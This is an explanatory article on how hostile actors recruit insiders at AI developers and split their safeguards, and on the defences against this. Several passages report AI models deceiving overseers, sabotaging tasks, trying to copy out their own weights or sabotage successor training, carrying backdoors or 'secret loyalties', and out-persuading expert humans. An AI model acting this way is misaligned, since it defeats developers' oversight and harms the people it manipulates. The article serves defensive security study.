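# Insider recruitment and coalition-splitting against AI developers: how hostile actors turn or divide people and systems, and how developers defend against it

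## What is being protected, and from whom

Companies that develop the most capable AI models need to protect those models, the methods used to build them, and their future plans. A hostile actor (a state, a rival company, a criminal group, a lone individual or even an AI system) can try to break in through the company's network, or it can use someone or something the company already trusts. In insider recruitment, the hostile actor persuades, pays or coerces a trusted person to misuse their access. In coalition-splitting, it targets a group whose members protect the company by having to agree or by watching one another, and it wins some of them over or turns them against each other. Both methods are much older than AI, and many of the best-known cases come from spying on governments. AI developers differ from earlier targets mainly in how much value is held in one set of files, and in having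 begun to give AI models accounts and permissions, which makes the models insiders too.

### Kinds of insider

An insider is a person or system with authorised access to an organisation's premises, data or machines. *Defining Insider Threats*, guidance from the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, defines an insider as any person who "has or had" authorised access or knowledge. That definition includes former employees, vendors and repair staff, but not software.

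*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI models should count as insiders. Models already run on classified US military networks, and in research settings they have deceived their overseers, sabotaged tasks and tried to copy themselves to outside systems. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour in adversarial tests may not carry over to ordinary use, but they note that odd behaviour has also appeared outside the laboratory. They call the risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by human insiders, which overstates the likeness, since nobody can threaten a model's family or check its references. But models have the same access as human insiders, and the definition of an insider depends on access.

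The important distinction among human insiders is whether they were recruited or planted. A recruited insider already has the organisation's trust when a hostile actor approaches them. Ana Montes was a clerk at the US Department of Justice who objected openly to US policy in Central America. Cuban intelligence noticed and contacted her, and from 1985 to 2001 she passed it American secrets, including the identities of undercover officers in Cuba. Sella Nevo, who led a study of AI model security at the research organisation RAND, describes the case in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). A planted insider takes the job to misuse it. Nevo's example is Kim Philby, whom the Soviets recruited as a Cambridge student and then directed towards the most sensitive parts of the British government.

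A self-motivated insider acts without a recruiter. The US Justice Department indicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, in March 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets, and a jury has since convicted him. Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) reported that a Chinese start-up had offered him the post of chief technology officer while he still worked at Google. An unwitting insider helps an attacker without knowing it. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) includes a 2008 case in which malware reached the US Department of Defense on a USB device that somebody had found in a parking lot on a base in the Middle East.

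Real cases mix these kinds. A recruiter doesn't have to say who he works for, so an employee who thinks she is helping a journalist may be both a recruited insider and an unwitting one.

### What a developer can lose

Model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model behaves. Whoever copies them can run the model. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing today's closed models at hundreds of millions of dollars. Running a stolen copy, by contrast, costs less than half a cent per 750 words or so, according to RAND's 2024 figures. The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and can train away the model's refusals.

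To steal a model's weights, an insider needs read access to the complete set (or to a key or server that gives it) and a way to move terabytes out unnoticed. Few jobs require such access, since most work with a model can go through an interface that returns answers without exposing the weights.

According to the *International AI Safety Report*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of such a theft as of December 2025. RAND had counted one irreversible leak of a leading model, arguably two: Meta's Llama in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. But Meta was giving Llama to nearly anyone who asked, Mistral had shared its model with customers, and Nevo himself does not regard either leak as a serious security failure. The lack of confirmed cases is little reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the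 top-end state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind a model, are harder to guard. They are small, and more people need them. RAND notes that a model's architecture can leave "in the mind of an engineer". Stealing such insights may require only a place on the right team. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, told Axios that someone who steals a chipmaker's secrets still has to build the hardware, whereas stolen AI code is useful almost immediately.

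Eavesdropping requires even less of an insider, who needs only to be in the building and unobserved for a few minutes. RAND's examples include planted microphones, hidden cameras and tapped lines, and the person who plants the device need not work on AI. Attackers posing as overnight janitors once installed keystroke recorders at the London offices of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank.

An eavesdropper may learn more about a developer's plans than about its technology, such as release dates, negotiating positions, and where the security team is short of staff. Some of this information concerns governments. The potential value of US Defense Department contracts for AI rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023, according to *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026). A developer that works closely with a defense ministry knows things a foreign intelligence service would otherwise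 have to steal from the ministry.

The integrity of models in use also needs protection. Banerjee and Aarne define this as freedom from secret or unauthorised changes. They separate attacks that make a model worse at its work from attacks that make it serve the attacker. The second kind ranges from political bias, to backdoors set off by a trigger phrase, to what they call secret loyalties, where the model pursues the attacker's interests in many different situations without a trigger. They think current models are not capable of this last kind of scheming.

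Sabotage of either sort requires the power to change training data, code, or the machines that run the model. It doesn't require taking data out of the company, so a control that looks only for outgoing data will miss it. It also doesn't always require an insider. Anthropic researchers found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes, and much training data comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. An insider might help by telling the attacker what the company's data filters let through. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden flaws in models, relays a Chinese news report that an intern sabotaged model training by tampering with code. This is the closest thing to a public insider case, but it is weak evidence.

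A person can exert covert influence without special access to data or machines if colleagues listen to them when deciding whom to hire, which partner to admit or how much to spend on security. RAND describes an investor who promotes a collaboration that then gives a third party legitimate access. Its one real example, the US government's accusation that Huawei used ordinary business dealings to take trade secrets, does not involve an AI developer.

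### Who the hostile actors are

States have the widest aims. They may want the models for their own economy and armed forces, knowledge of what other governments do with AI, or the power to corrupt a model an adversary relies on. Such corruption is still mostly a forecast, and Banerjee and Aarne think attempts to degrade models are unlikely until AI matters more to weapons. Unlike other actors, states can commit crimes with impunity and reach an employee through relatives who live in their territory.

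*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on consultations with more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked a national strategy for deterring state theft and sabotage as the field's most important task. Some of the co-authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers. They disclose that several of the paper's proposals would benefit the company. A deterrence strategy would hardly do so.

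Rival companies want methods and plans. Criminal groups want money, from ransom or from selling what they steal. Individuals act for money, out of grievance or belief, or for fun. Nevo calls fun a surprisingly common motive among less capable attackers. Banerjee and Aarne also list terrorist organisations as potential attackers.

An AI system belongs on the list when its goals differ from those its developer intended. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) gives two examples of what such a system might do inside a company. It might copy out its own weights, or it might sabotage the training of its successor. People can also use AI to manipulate or deceive, and CISA's latest revision of its insider threat guide has new material on this, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*.

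### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

Security depends on who is attacking, so RAND's study sorts attacks into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each security level is what it would take to thwart attacks of the same number. The effort figures below are Nevo's own, from his interview with Rodriguez and Harris.

| Capacity | Typical attacker | Rough effort | Measures bearing on insiders at the matching security level |
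|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | A hobbyist, or a hacker trying one trick on many sites | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: access logs, basic security training |
| OC2 | A professional hacker, or a capable group making a modest effort | Several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: logging of all sensitive actions, but insiders are outside the threat model |
| OC3 | A large criminal group, industrial spies, or an insider | Dozens of people and up to $1 million for a group; an insider has fewer resources and more access | SL3: an insider threat programme, approval by several people for sensitive access |
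| OC4 | State-backed groups on routine operations | Hundreds of people, up to $10 million | SL4: occasional integrity tests of staff, vetting of investors |
| OC5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Perhaps thousands of people and $1 billion | SL5: supervised access to the weights for everyone |

The levels are based on 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at the weights, in nine categories. Most of the vectors are technical. Five come under human intelligence: bribes and cooperation, extortion, placing a candidate, leverage over the organisation itself, and access that its own leaders approve. RAND listed a vector if it found a real attack of that kind, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several of them vouched for cases that are not public. Experts then rated how feasible each vector was for each capacity, from one to five.

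Insiders first appear at the third level. RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a company at SL2, but SL2 does not defend against them. RAND groups them with criminal gangs in OC3 for two reasons. Both are already past the first line of defence, the gang through a software flaw nobody else knows about and the insider through authorised access, and defending against either costs about the same.

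OC3 covers a disgruntled employee who acts alone, but an employee cultivated by a foreign intelligence service is part of an OC4 or OC5 operation. A company that has reached SL3 has therefore not necessarily prepared for an insider working with a foreign service. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

Nevo uses a calculation to show why the number of people with access matters. Suppose a chief executive could name 50 employees, each 98% certain not to steal the weights. If all of them can read the weights in full, the chance that none leaks them is 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one does is about 64%. The 98% figure is illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the 50 employees act independently.

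The ratings are less certain on the human side than the scale suggests. RAND interviewed 32 experts, of whom 14 came from leading AI companies and only two specialized in insider threats. Their opinions on human intelligence operations varied widely, but they generally agreed that insiders are a serious source of risk. The scale also covers only one asset. RAND left algorithmic insights and model integrity out of scope, so a high security level is not evidence that a company's meetings are private or its training data clean.

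### Coalition-splitting

One of the SL3 measures, approval by several people, makes the group of approvers a target. Coalition-splitting means winning over some members of a group, or turning them against each other, when the group's joint consent or mutual watchfulness is a safeguard. The phrase is only descriptive and has no settled literature. The nearest official term is probably CISA's "collusive threats", in which one or more insiders work with an outsider, but it doesn't cover turning members against each other.

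Suppose an engineer at a company may copy the weights once any one of ten senior colleagues approves. The rule nominally requires two people to agree, but a hostile actor who already has the engineer needs only one approver, and can pick whichever of the ten is most indebted, most resentful, or most likely to sign whatever a friend sends. If each approver independently has a 2% chance of giving way, the chance that at least one of the ten would is about 18%. The company presumably added the other nine approvers for convenience, but they make the rule weaker than it would be with a single named approver.

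Employees' watchfulness can fail as a safeguard even if nobody is recruited. Nevo says there is a lot of evidence that when an insider goes bad, some of the people around them usually suspect it, and that much depends on whether they speak up. But if two teams distrust each other enough, a report from one about the other looks like score-settling and no longer works as a safeguard.

### People who are not hostile insiders

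Definitions based on access and harm include people who are not acting as anyone's agent. Pistillo and colleagues list Edward Snowden and Chelsea Manning, who gave secrets to the press, alongside Montes and the FBI official Robert Hanssen, who gave them to foreign intelligence services. This grouping is reasonable for designing access limits, because a cap on copying works the same way whatever the motive, but it is a poor guide to whom a company should distrust.

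A whistleblower discloses what they believe to be wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, such as a manager, a regulator or sometimes the public. A critic disagrees, perhaps loudly, but takes nothing. Someone who changes employer takes their skill along, which is unavoidable in a field where so much of the knowledge is in people's heads. Ding's offence was taking the files, and without that he would have been another engineer changing jobs.

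Recruiters build their stories on ordinary convictions. Nevo's examples are that AI should be open to everyone, that the company should be more transparent, and that progress should be slower. A security team that treats such views as warning signs will confuse these people with hostile insiders and spend most of its time on the innocent. Plenty of other people objected to the same policy as Montes and never passed anything to Cuba, so her open dissent looks like a clue only in hindsight.

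The team would also lose its best source of information, since staff who have seen a colleague punished for an opinion will hesitate to report odd behavior by anyone else. An employee who has a real worry and nobody inside to take it to is also probably easier to recruit, because an outsider who offers to listen is the only one offering.

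## Recognising an attempt to recruit an employee

Recruitment usually takes months or years, and an employee who knows how it normally proceeds can report it before doing anything wrong. *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (Burkett, 2013), published in a CIA journal, is one of the most detailed public accounts of how the agency's officers find and win over foreigners with access to secrets. It lists six steps: spotting a person with useful access, assessing them, developing a relationship, recruiting them, handling them once they work for the service, and finally passing them to another officer or ending contact. The target sees only part of this process. Other countries' services may work differently, and court cases include only the recruitments that were discovered.

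### What a target can notice

Employees can seldom tell when a recruiter has selected them as a target. Recruiters pick people for what they can access, which isn't always what the company guards most closely. Saudi Arabia wanted Ahmad Abouammo, who worked at Twitter, to provide private information about users who criticised the kingdom. Prosecutors said he passed it on for hundreds of thousands of dollars. A US court convicted him in 2022 of spying for Saudi Arabia and sentenced him to 42 months in prison, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried in October 2026. AI developers also hold private information about their users, including what people type into chatbots. A support worker who can open those conversations may interest a state as much as an engineer who can access the model weights. About the only visible sign at this stage is an outsider asking which colleague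 does what, which is worth a short note to the security team.

A recruiter's first contact tends to look like ordinary social life. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes how Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman who gathered information for a contact in the Chinese government, met James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer, at their country club. Kuo met Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, at a party in northern Virginia in 2006. Catherine Marinis-Yaqub, a former CIA officer who now advises executives, says approaches can look like chance encounters at gyms or coffee shops (*Help wanted*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times).

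Employees can't treat every new acquaintance as a suspect, but they can notice whether the conversation keeps coming back to their employer and whether the acquaintance's account of their own job holds up when someone checks it. If either seems suspicious, the employee should report the name the acquaintance gave, how they met and what the acquaintance asked.

The officer next builds trust. In Burkett's description, he moves from associate to friend to confidant through small favours, praise and shared interests, hoping the target will come to see him as one of the few people who understand them. Kuo took Bergersen to restaurants and paid for trips to Las Vegas, including the gambling. He also said he was setting up a defence consulting firm in Taiwan that would need partners. Bergersen was thinking of leaving government for that kind of work.

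Signs of a recruitment attempt include generosity the target could never return and an offer that closely fits a hope they have mentioned. For an AI researcher, the offer might be an advisory post or a paid talk abroad. A company can reasonably ask staff to report any offer of paid outside work in their field, so that they don't have to decide whether a friend is a spy.

The first request is usually small. Burkett's classic example is an internal telephone directory, which is worth little but isn't public. Kuo asked Fondren, who was trying to start a consulting business, to write opinion papers on Asia for a friend in Hong Kong who supposedly worked in academia. Fondren earned $800 to $1,500 for each paper and never found another client for the business. In 2001 he went back to work for the government, regained his Top Secret clearance, and kept writing the papers.

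An early sign of recruitment can be an outsider asking for information they couldn't look up, however dull, or paying more for an answer than it seems to be worth. This is the best time to report the contact, because the employee has probably done nothing wrong yet. At this stage, a hostile recruiter also most resembles a legitimate research firm that pays specialists for an hour of their time. The employee can ask who the final client is, and should treat a vague answer as a reason to stop.

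The requests then become more sensitive. Kuo asked Bergersen for open-source reports from his office, then for restricted documents, and then for classified ones. An FBI camera hidden in a rental car filmed Bergersen saying he would go to jail if anyone found out. Kuo assured him that he would only take notes, and tucked a bundle of folded bills into Bergersen's shirt pocket. Fondren's papers also came to include material classified Secret.

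Kuo told both Bergersen and Fondren that the information was going to Taiwan. This is a false flag, in which the recruiter lies about whom he works for. Bergersen believed it, but Herbig thinks Fondren probably didn't, since Fondren had met the contact in China. Besides the growing requests, a target may notice being rushed. The officers Burkett describes present the opportunity as fleeting and press for a quick commitment.

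By this stage the target has something to hide, so the company needs to have explained beforehand how it treats people who come forward late. If the only known outcome is dismissal, an employee who has handed over one harmless document has a strong reason to keep quiet, and the recruiter benefits without having to threaten anyone. Bergersen received 57 months in prison and Fondren 36. The FBI found Kuo through an address book in another Chinese espionage case, not through an alert colleague.

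Employees don't need proof of a recruitment attempt to report a contact. Two employees in different teams may each mention a pleasant consultant with a client in Singapore, and only someone who reads both reports can see that they met the same consultant.

### MICE and the record of known spies

The usual explanation of why people agree to be recruited is MICE, short for money, ideology, coercion (or compromise) and ego. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney, 2014) traces it to the memoir of Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979. Coercion includes blackmail, as well as cases where someone has made a mistake and thinks only a foreign service can get them out of it. Ego includes the wish to feel important, and Burkett adds revenge, as when an officer has been passed over for promotion.

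The best public data for checking this come from PERSEREC, a US Defense Department centre that has studied espionage since 1986. Herbig's report covers 209 Americans who began spying between 1947 and 2015. The database includes some who defected, died or received immunity before they were convicted, where the evidence was clear. Coders used press accounts, books and other open sources to assign each person a sole or main motive.

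| Sole or main motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 | 102 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 | 52 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 | 27 |
| Ingratiation (the wish to please someone) | 5 | 7 | 7 | 19 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Thrills | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Recognition or ego | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 | 209 |

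Money accounts for almost half of the total in this test. Ideology accounts for a fairly large share if it includes loyalty to another country. Coercion was the main motive for only five people, all of whom began before 1980. Burkett offers one reason, which is that CIA training discourages coercion because coerced agents are resentful and do as little as they can. Ingratiation, which MICE leaves out, accounts for nearly four times as many people as coercion.

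Single motives are also becoming rarer. In the earliest group, 44 of 68 people had only one motive, compared with 22 of 67 in the latest. When Herbig counts every motive, including minor ones, recognition rises from 2 mentions in the earliest group to 18 in the latest, and ingratiation from 6 to 22.

These numbers are small and have changed between reports. The Washington Times (2008) reported that, of the 37 people then in the database who had begun spying since 1990, ideology or allegiance had mainly driven 17 and money only 10. Herbig warned at the time that the cases since 2000 were too few to show a trend. The 2017 report covered 67 people who had begun since 1990, with money and divided loyalties almost equally common as motives, at 25 and 24. Some of the change may come from a broader definition of a case, since the later report also includes leaks, export violations and theft of trade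 secrets.

Identifying a spy's motive also takes judgement. Spies tend to describe their motives favourably once caught, and "money" may stand for something else. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who sold the names of Soviet agents, later said he wanted the money because it showed he wasn't a failure. Charney, a psychiatrist who interviewed three other spies, came to a similar view in earlier work that Herbig cites. Few spies got rich. Of those who began since 1990, 68% received no payment, many because the authorities caught them first or because they weren't spying for money.

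For a company, the most useful figures may be those on how people started spying. About half of the earliest group volunteered, as did 64% in the 1980s and 59% after 1990. Among the recruits in that last group, a foreign intelligence service had recruited 59%, a friend 30% and a relative 11%. An approach by a foreign service therefore started only about a quarter of the known cases since 1990, and lessons about suspicious strangers don't address the rest.

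That fraction can't be applied directly to an AI company. The database covers only US citizens, most of whom worked for the government or its armed forces. It leaves out everyone who refused an approach and everyone who hasn't been caught. Recruits may well be under-represented, because a skilled intelligence service presumably protects them better than volunteers who telephone an embassy can protect themselves.

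### RASCLS, an account of how persuasion works

Burkett criticises MICE for treating agents as a collection of weaknesses. He prefers six principles, abbreviated as RASCLS, from the psychologist Robert Cialdini's 1984 book *Influence*: reciprocation, authority, scarcity, commitment and consistency, liking, and social proof.

Most of these have already appeared in the Kuo case. The Las Vegas trips created a debt (reciprocation) and a friendship (liking). A recruiter conveys authority by appearing able to hire consultants and pay them well, creates scarcity by saying the offer won't last, and offers social proof by assuring the target that other sensible people have done the same.

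Commitment and consistency is perhaps the most important of the six for an employee to understand, because it explains how a person with no wish to betray anyone can end up doing so. People want to act consistently with what they have already done. Burkett's example is American airmen held prisoner in the Korean War, whose Chinese interrogators got them to admit that life in the United States wasn't perfect, and then to write the admission down, expand it and defend it. Some eventually claimed on film that they had dropped germ bombs. Many prisoners never went that far, but enough did for their confessions to be useful as propaganda.

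Cialdini's experiments tested a less obvious form of reciprocation, in which people return a concession. When someone makes a large request and then quickly replaces it with a smaller one, people feel they owe a concession in return. They agree to the smaller request more often than people who hear only that one. For example, an employee who has just refused to discuss a model's architecture may feel that it would be rude not to at least say how big the team is.

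MICE describes what a person wants, while RASCLS describes how someone else can influence them. The Ames case shows why both are needed. In 1985 Ames walked into the Soviet embassy intending to make a single exchange for $50,000. Money explains that visit, but it doesn't explain why he went on to write out a list of nearly every CIA source in the Soviet Union. He did so after the KGB officer who received him talked about keeping him safe and made no threats.

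The evidence for RASCLS in espionage is thinner than for MICE, though. Cialdini's work concerns people who sell things, raise funds and ask favours. Burkett supports its use in spying with cases and his own experience, but doesn't compare officers who use the principles with officers who don't. PERSEREC's motive categories can't show whether RASCLS works in espionage either, since they record why people spied and not what anyone did to persuade them. Herbig, discussing Burkett's article, sensibly adds that a favour may reliably produce some favour in return, but usually an innocent one.

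RASCLS is useful for teaching employees what pressure feels like, but it is poor evidence about any particular colleague, because nearly everyone has experienced all six principles in ordinary dealings with salespeople and friends.

### The critical path from trouble to harm

Whether an approach succeeds depends partly on what is happening in the target's life. *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (Shaw and Sellers, 2015) describes a sequence of four factors. A person brings predispositions to the job, such as a drinking problem, a history of breaking rules, or ties to an adversary. Stress then aggravates these predispositions. The person begins to behave in ways that worry others, and the organisation responds badly or not at all. Risk rises as these factors accumulate. Very few employees show all four, and a good response from the organisation can interrupt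 the sequence.

Thomas Dolce, a civilian employee of the US Army, has been cited as an example of someone who spied while under stress. His mother died suddenly, and about a year later doctors found that his wife had cancer. He said that he did most of his spying in the three years before his wife died.

Shaw and Sellers also report figures from studies of known offenders. In one study, 92% had at least one bad experience at work, such as a poor review or a conflict, before giving protected information to a foreign government. In another, 80% had already come to their employer's attention for problems such as lateness, arguments or security violations. Of 24 convicted American spies, 20 had difficulties with alcohol.

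The researchers started from people who had done harm and looked backwards, so their findings don't show how often the same warning signs appear among people who do no harm. Without that rate, we can't judge how useful a sign is. Suppose one employee in a thousand is passing secrets, and half of all ordinary employees have had a bad review or a quarrel at work. Then learning that someone has had one raises the chance that they are a spy from 1 in 1,000 to a little under 2 in 1,000. The half is a guess, but the 92% means very little until someone measures the real share among ordinary employees.

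Hindsight also makes ordinary facts look sinister, as it did with Ana Montes's politics. Shaw and Sellers mention that Montes, who became an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, had spent summers with her family in Puerto Rico and a student year in Madrid. They count travel connected with an adversary as a possible indicator, which at an AI company would cover many foreign researchers who visit their parents. They also mention that Montes alienated colleagues, while Burkett mentions that she won several awards for her analysis and rose steadily. Shaw and Sellers state flatly that well-adjusted people don't commit such acts, but that claim can't be tested by studying only offenders. Their model would be most likely to miss a calm believer like Montes.

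Shaw and Sellers write that the ability to predict who will do harm is "not well established", and they propose the framework mainly for assessing employees who have already come to the security team's attention. In *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for current personnel security*, Shaw has since added the "crime scripts" that accompany insider acts, but he still describes the pathway in terms of past insiders.

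The part about the organisation's response is more reliable because it doesn't depend on predicting what anyone will do. After a violent episode and a demotion, the US Army took away Chelsea Manning's weapon but left her access to classified systems. A company dismissed its chief information officer for monitoring executives' messages, and years later he attacked its network. He said he did it because security staff had treated him in a rude and humiliating way. A manager can cut off an employee's access and be civil about it, whether or not the employee would ever have done any harm.

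Risk scores also need careful handling because, as Shaw and Sellers suggest, intelligence officers could use the same scores to judge whom to recruit. A company's file ranking employees by debt, drinking and resentment would be valuable to a hostile service.

### What AI companies teach their staff

AI companies have begun to train employees to recognise recruitment attempts. The Journal's report, based on people familiar with the sessions, gives the most detail about OpenAI. In one scenario, a spy who regularly turns up with a child at a San Francisco playground befriends an OpenAI employee who is there with their own child, and asks about work during small talk. The company also warns that outsiders might offer money, listen in at cafes or try seduction. Anthropic and Google employees have received similar warnings. The training and warnings began before prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer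 in October over a hidden recording device. He has pleaded not guilty.

Some of the instructions require no judgement about people. OpenAI tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has compromised the cleaning or kitchen staff. These precautions make it harder to identify employees or pick up confidential information in passing. Compliance is also easy to check, for example by looking at the whiteboards in the evening.

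The warnings about seduction are harder to judge. OpenAI tells a story in which a foreign intelligence service sent a blond woman with champagne to a US diplomat in Russia, then a redheaded woman, and then a young man. PERSEREC's record offers little evidence that this case is typical, and OpenAI presumably uses it because it is memorable. An employee who concludes from it that spies are glamorous and abrupt may be less prepared for someone like Kuo, who played golf and knew people in the furniture trade.

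On the other hand, coercion may be more common at AI companies than among American officials. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ many foreign nationals, some of whom presumably have relatives within a hostile state's reach. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in its stock-market filing that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join. An employee under this kind of pressure will already recognise the approach, but needs to believe that they won't lose their job or visa for reporting it and that the company can help their family. Trainers can promise that reporting won't put a job or visa at risk, if management means it, but a company can do little for the family.

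Defences against recruitment often neglect senior people. Aernout Reijmer, a former security chief at the chip-equipment maker ASML, told Reuters that about 90% of companies completely ignore the risk of an executive falling prey to a spy, because it sounds like James Bond. The figure is his own estimate, and he now runs a security business. He thinks the biggest technology firms usually have decent defences. But Kathy Lavinder, who recruits security staff, points out that a security team has no veto over an executive's private life, and that applies to those firms too.

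It is unclear whether any of this training changes behaviour. The Journal's sources describe only what OpenAI teaches, and an employee who can retell the playground story might still not recognise the stranger. Reports may increase after a session simply because there are more false alarms. A company could learn more by training some offices a few months before others and comparing how many reports from each are found, after investigation, to involve an outsider with a false story.

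Some evidence supports Nevo's view that the people around an insider usually suspect something. In a study of insider attacks in banking and finance that Shaw and Sellers cite, somebody else had specific information about the insider's plans or activities in 31% of cases, usually a coworker. Shaw and Sellers write that coworkers keep quiet because they don't want to ruin a career, fear retribution, or think management likes the person. More vivid training on spies would address none of these concerns. A company might do better to tell staff, in general terms, what happened after the last few reports, including the ones that came to nothing and did the colleague no harm.

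### AI as a persuader

Employees may also receive approaches written by an AI model. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute first released in June, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first experiment, British participants rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat on a neutral subject.

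The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, received pay for research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points. AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did and 8.2 points more than ordinary people did. In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. AI still moved opinion 4.1 points more than they did.

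The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost at once, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed, it lost its advantage and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The advantage seems to come from the number of claims it made, which was about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when constrained. Accuracy mattered little, and participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up.

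In the last experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and AI by about 21 pence.

These experiments didn't measure recruitment. The participants were paid survey volunteers who could lose at most a pound, while a spy risks prison and must keep taking that risk for months or years. The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, they detected no effect on a new decision to donate. A recruiter can return to the same person many times, which might make up for the fading, but the experiments didn't test repeated contact, friendship, or a request to break a rule.

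The study is more relevant to the early stages of an approach. A model that poses as a human recruiter or fellow researcher has to write at a human pace to avoid revealing that it is an AI. These results suggest that at that pace it would lose its advantage over experts but still argue about as well as a coached champion debater. One operator could also run many such conversations at once. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations with the public. They also point out that a persuasive model still has to reach its target, and that platforms' identity checks may prevent this.

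Long, well-informed correspondence used to be some evidence that the writer was a real person interested in the employee's work, because few people would go to so much trouble to deceive someone. It is weaker evidence now that it takes little effort to produce. An employee who receives such messages can check whether the writer works where they claim to by contacting that employer through a phone number or address found independently.

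## Vetting staff and contractors

Hiring also starts with verifying the applicant's identity. Checks on past jobs, debts or criminal records are useless if the applicant is using somebody else's name. North Korea has exploited this on a large scale, and US prosecutions show fairly precisely which checks its workers can get past.

### False remote workers

The workers are skilled programmers, many living in North Korea, China or Russia, who apply for remote jobs under other people's names. When an American company hires one, it mails a laptop to an address in the United States. An accomplice there sets it up so the worker can operate it from abroad, and the logins appear to come from an American house. Investigators call a house full of these machines a laptop farm. The wages pass through the accomplice's accounts to the North Korean government, which spends them on weapons.

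The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes a scheme that ran from about 2021 to October 2024. Two New Jersey men and their partners used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies. At least five accomplices kept hundreds of company computers in their homes. The scheme earned North Korea more than $5 million and cost the companies at least $3 million in legal fees, network repairs and other damage. One of the two men was sentenced to nine years in prison and the other to seven years and eight months.

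In October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people, the seizure of about 187 devices, and operations at more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas. According to The National Law Review's *DOJ Makes Progress in Dismantling N. Korean IT Worker Fraud*, the indictment covers more than 70 companies and over $3 million in revenue between 2019 and 2025. These cases are probably a small part of the total. Volz, in *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream*, reports that the security company CrowdStrike found an average of two new cases a day in September.

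Unlike Kim Philby, most of these workers seem to want the salary, but they still have whatever access the job brings. In the New Jersey case, a worker abroad got into the files of a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment and, between January and April 2024, took technical data whose export the US government restricts. The FBI has also warned that some workers steal company data and demand money for it.

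An employer has to verify that the documents are genuine, that they belong to the applicant, that the same person then does the work, and that the laptop is at that person's home. The FBI published a list of checks in July 2025. The right-hand column below draws on later cases and on inferences from how the scheme works.

| Check | What it can expose | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Contacting former employers and universities directly | Invented jobs and degrees | A stolen identity whose real owner has a genuine record |
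| Video interview with a clear background, a look out of the window and a hand waved across the face | A false location, or AI-generated video | An accomplice who attends in the worker's place |
| Comparing pictures from the interview with later meetings | One person interviewing and another doing the job | An accomplice who appears every time |
| Fingerprinting or a drug test in person | An applicant who can't travel to the appointment | An accomplice who attends the appointment |
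| Sending the laptop only to the address on the identity document | Delivery to a laptop farm | An accomplice who has lent their own name and address |
| Comparing bank details across all employees | Several employees paid through one accomplice | A company that has hired only one such worker |

Nearly all of these checks are vulnerable to accomplices. In November 2025, the Justice Department described how three Americans had lent their names to workers abroad and kept the laptops at home. Two of them, including a serving soldier who received at least $51,397, also took drug tests for the workers. Because the names, addresses and faces belonged to real people, a criminal records search would have returned accurate results about the accomplice instead of the worker. By October 2026, Volz reports, the FBI was warning that accomplices also supplied fingerprints, appeared on camera and joined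 work meetings.

Skadden's *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud* (2026), a law firm's note to employers, repeats the security consultancy Unit 42's advice that no single control is enough. This is right, but the checks in the table don't fail independently. An accomplice who is willing to turn up in person can defeat several of them, so a company gains little by adding another check that the same accomplice could defeat.

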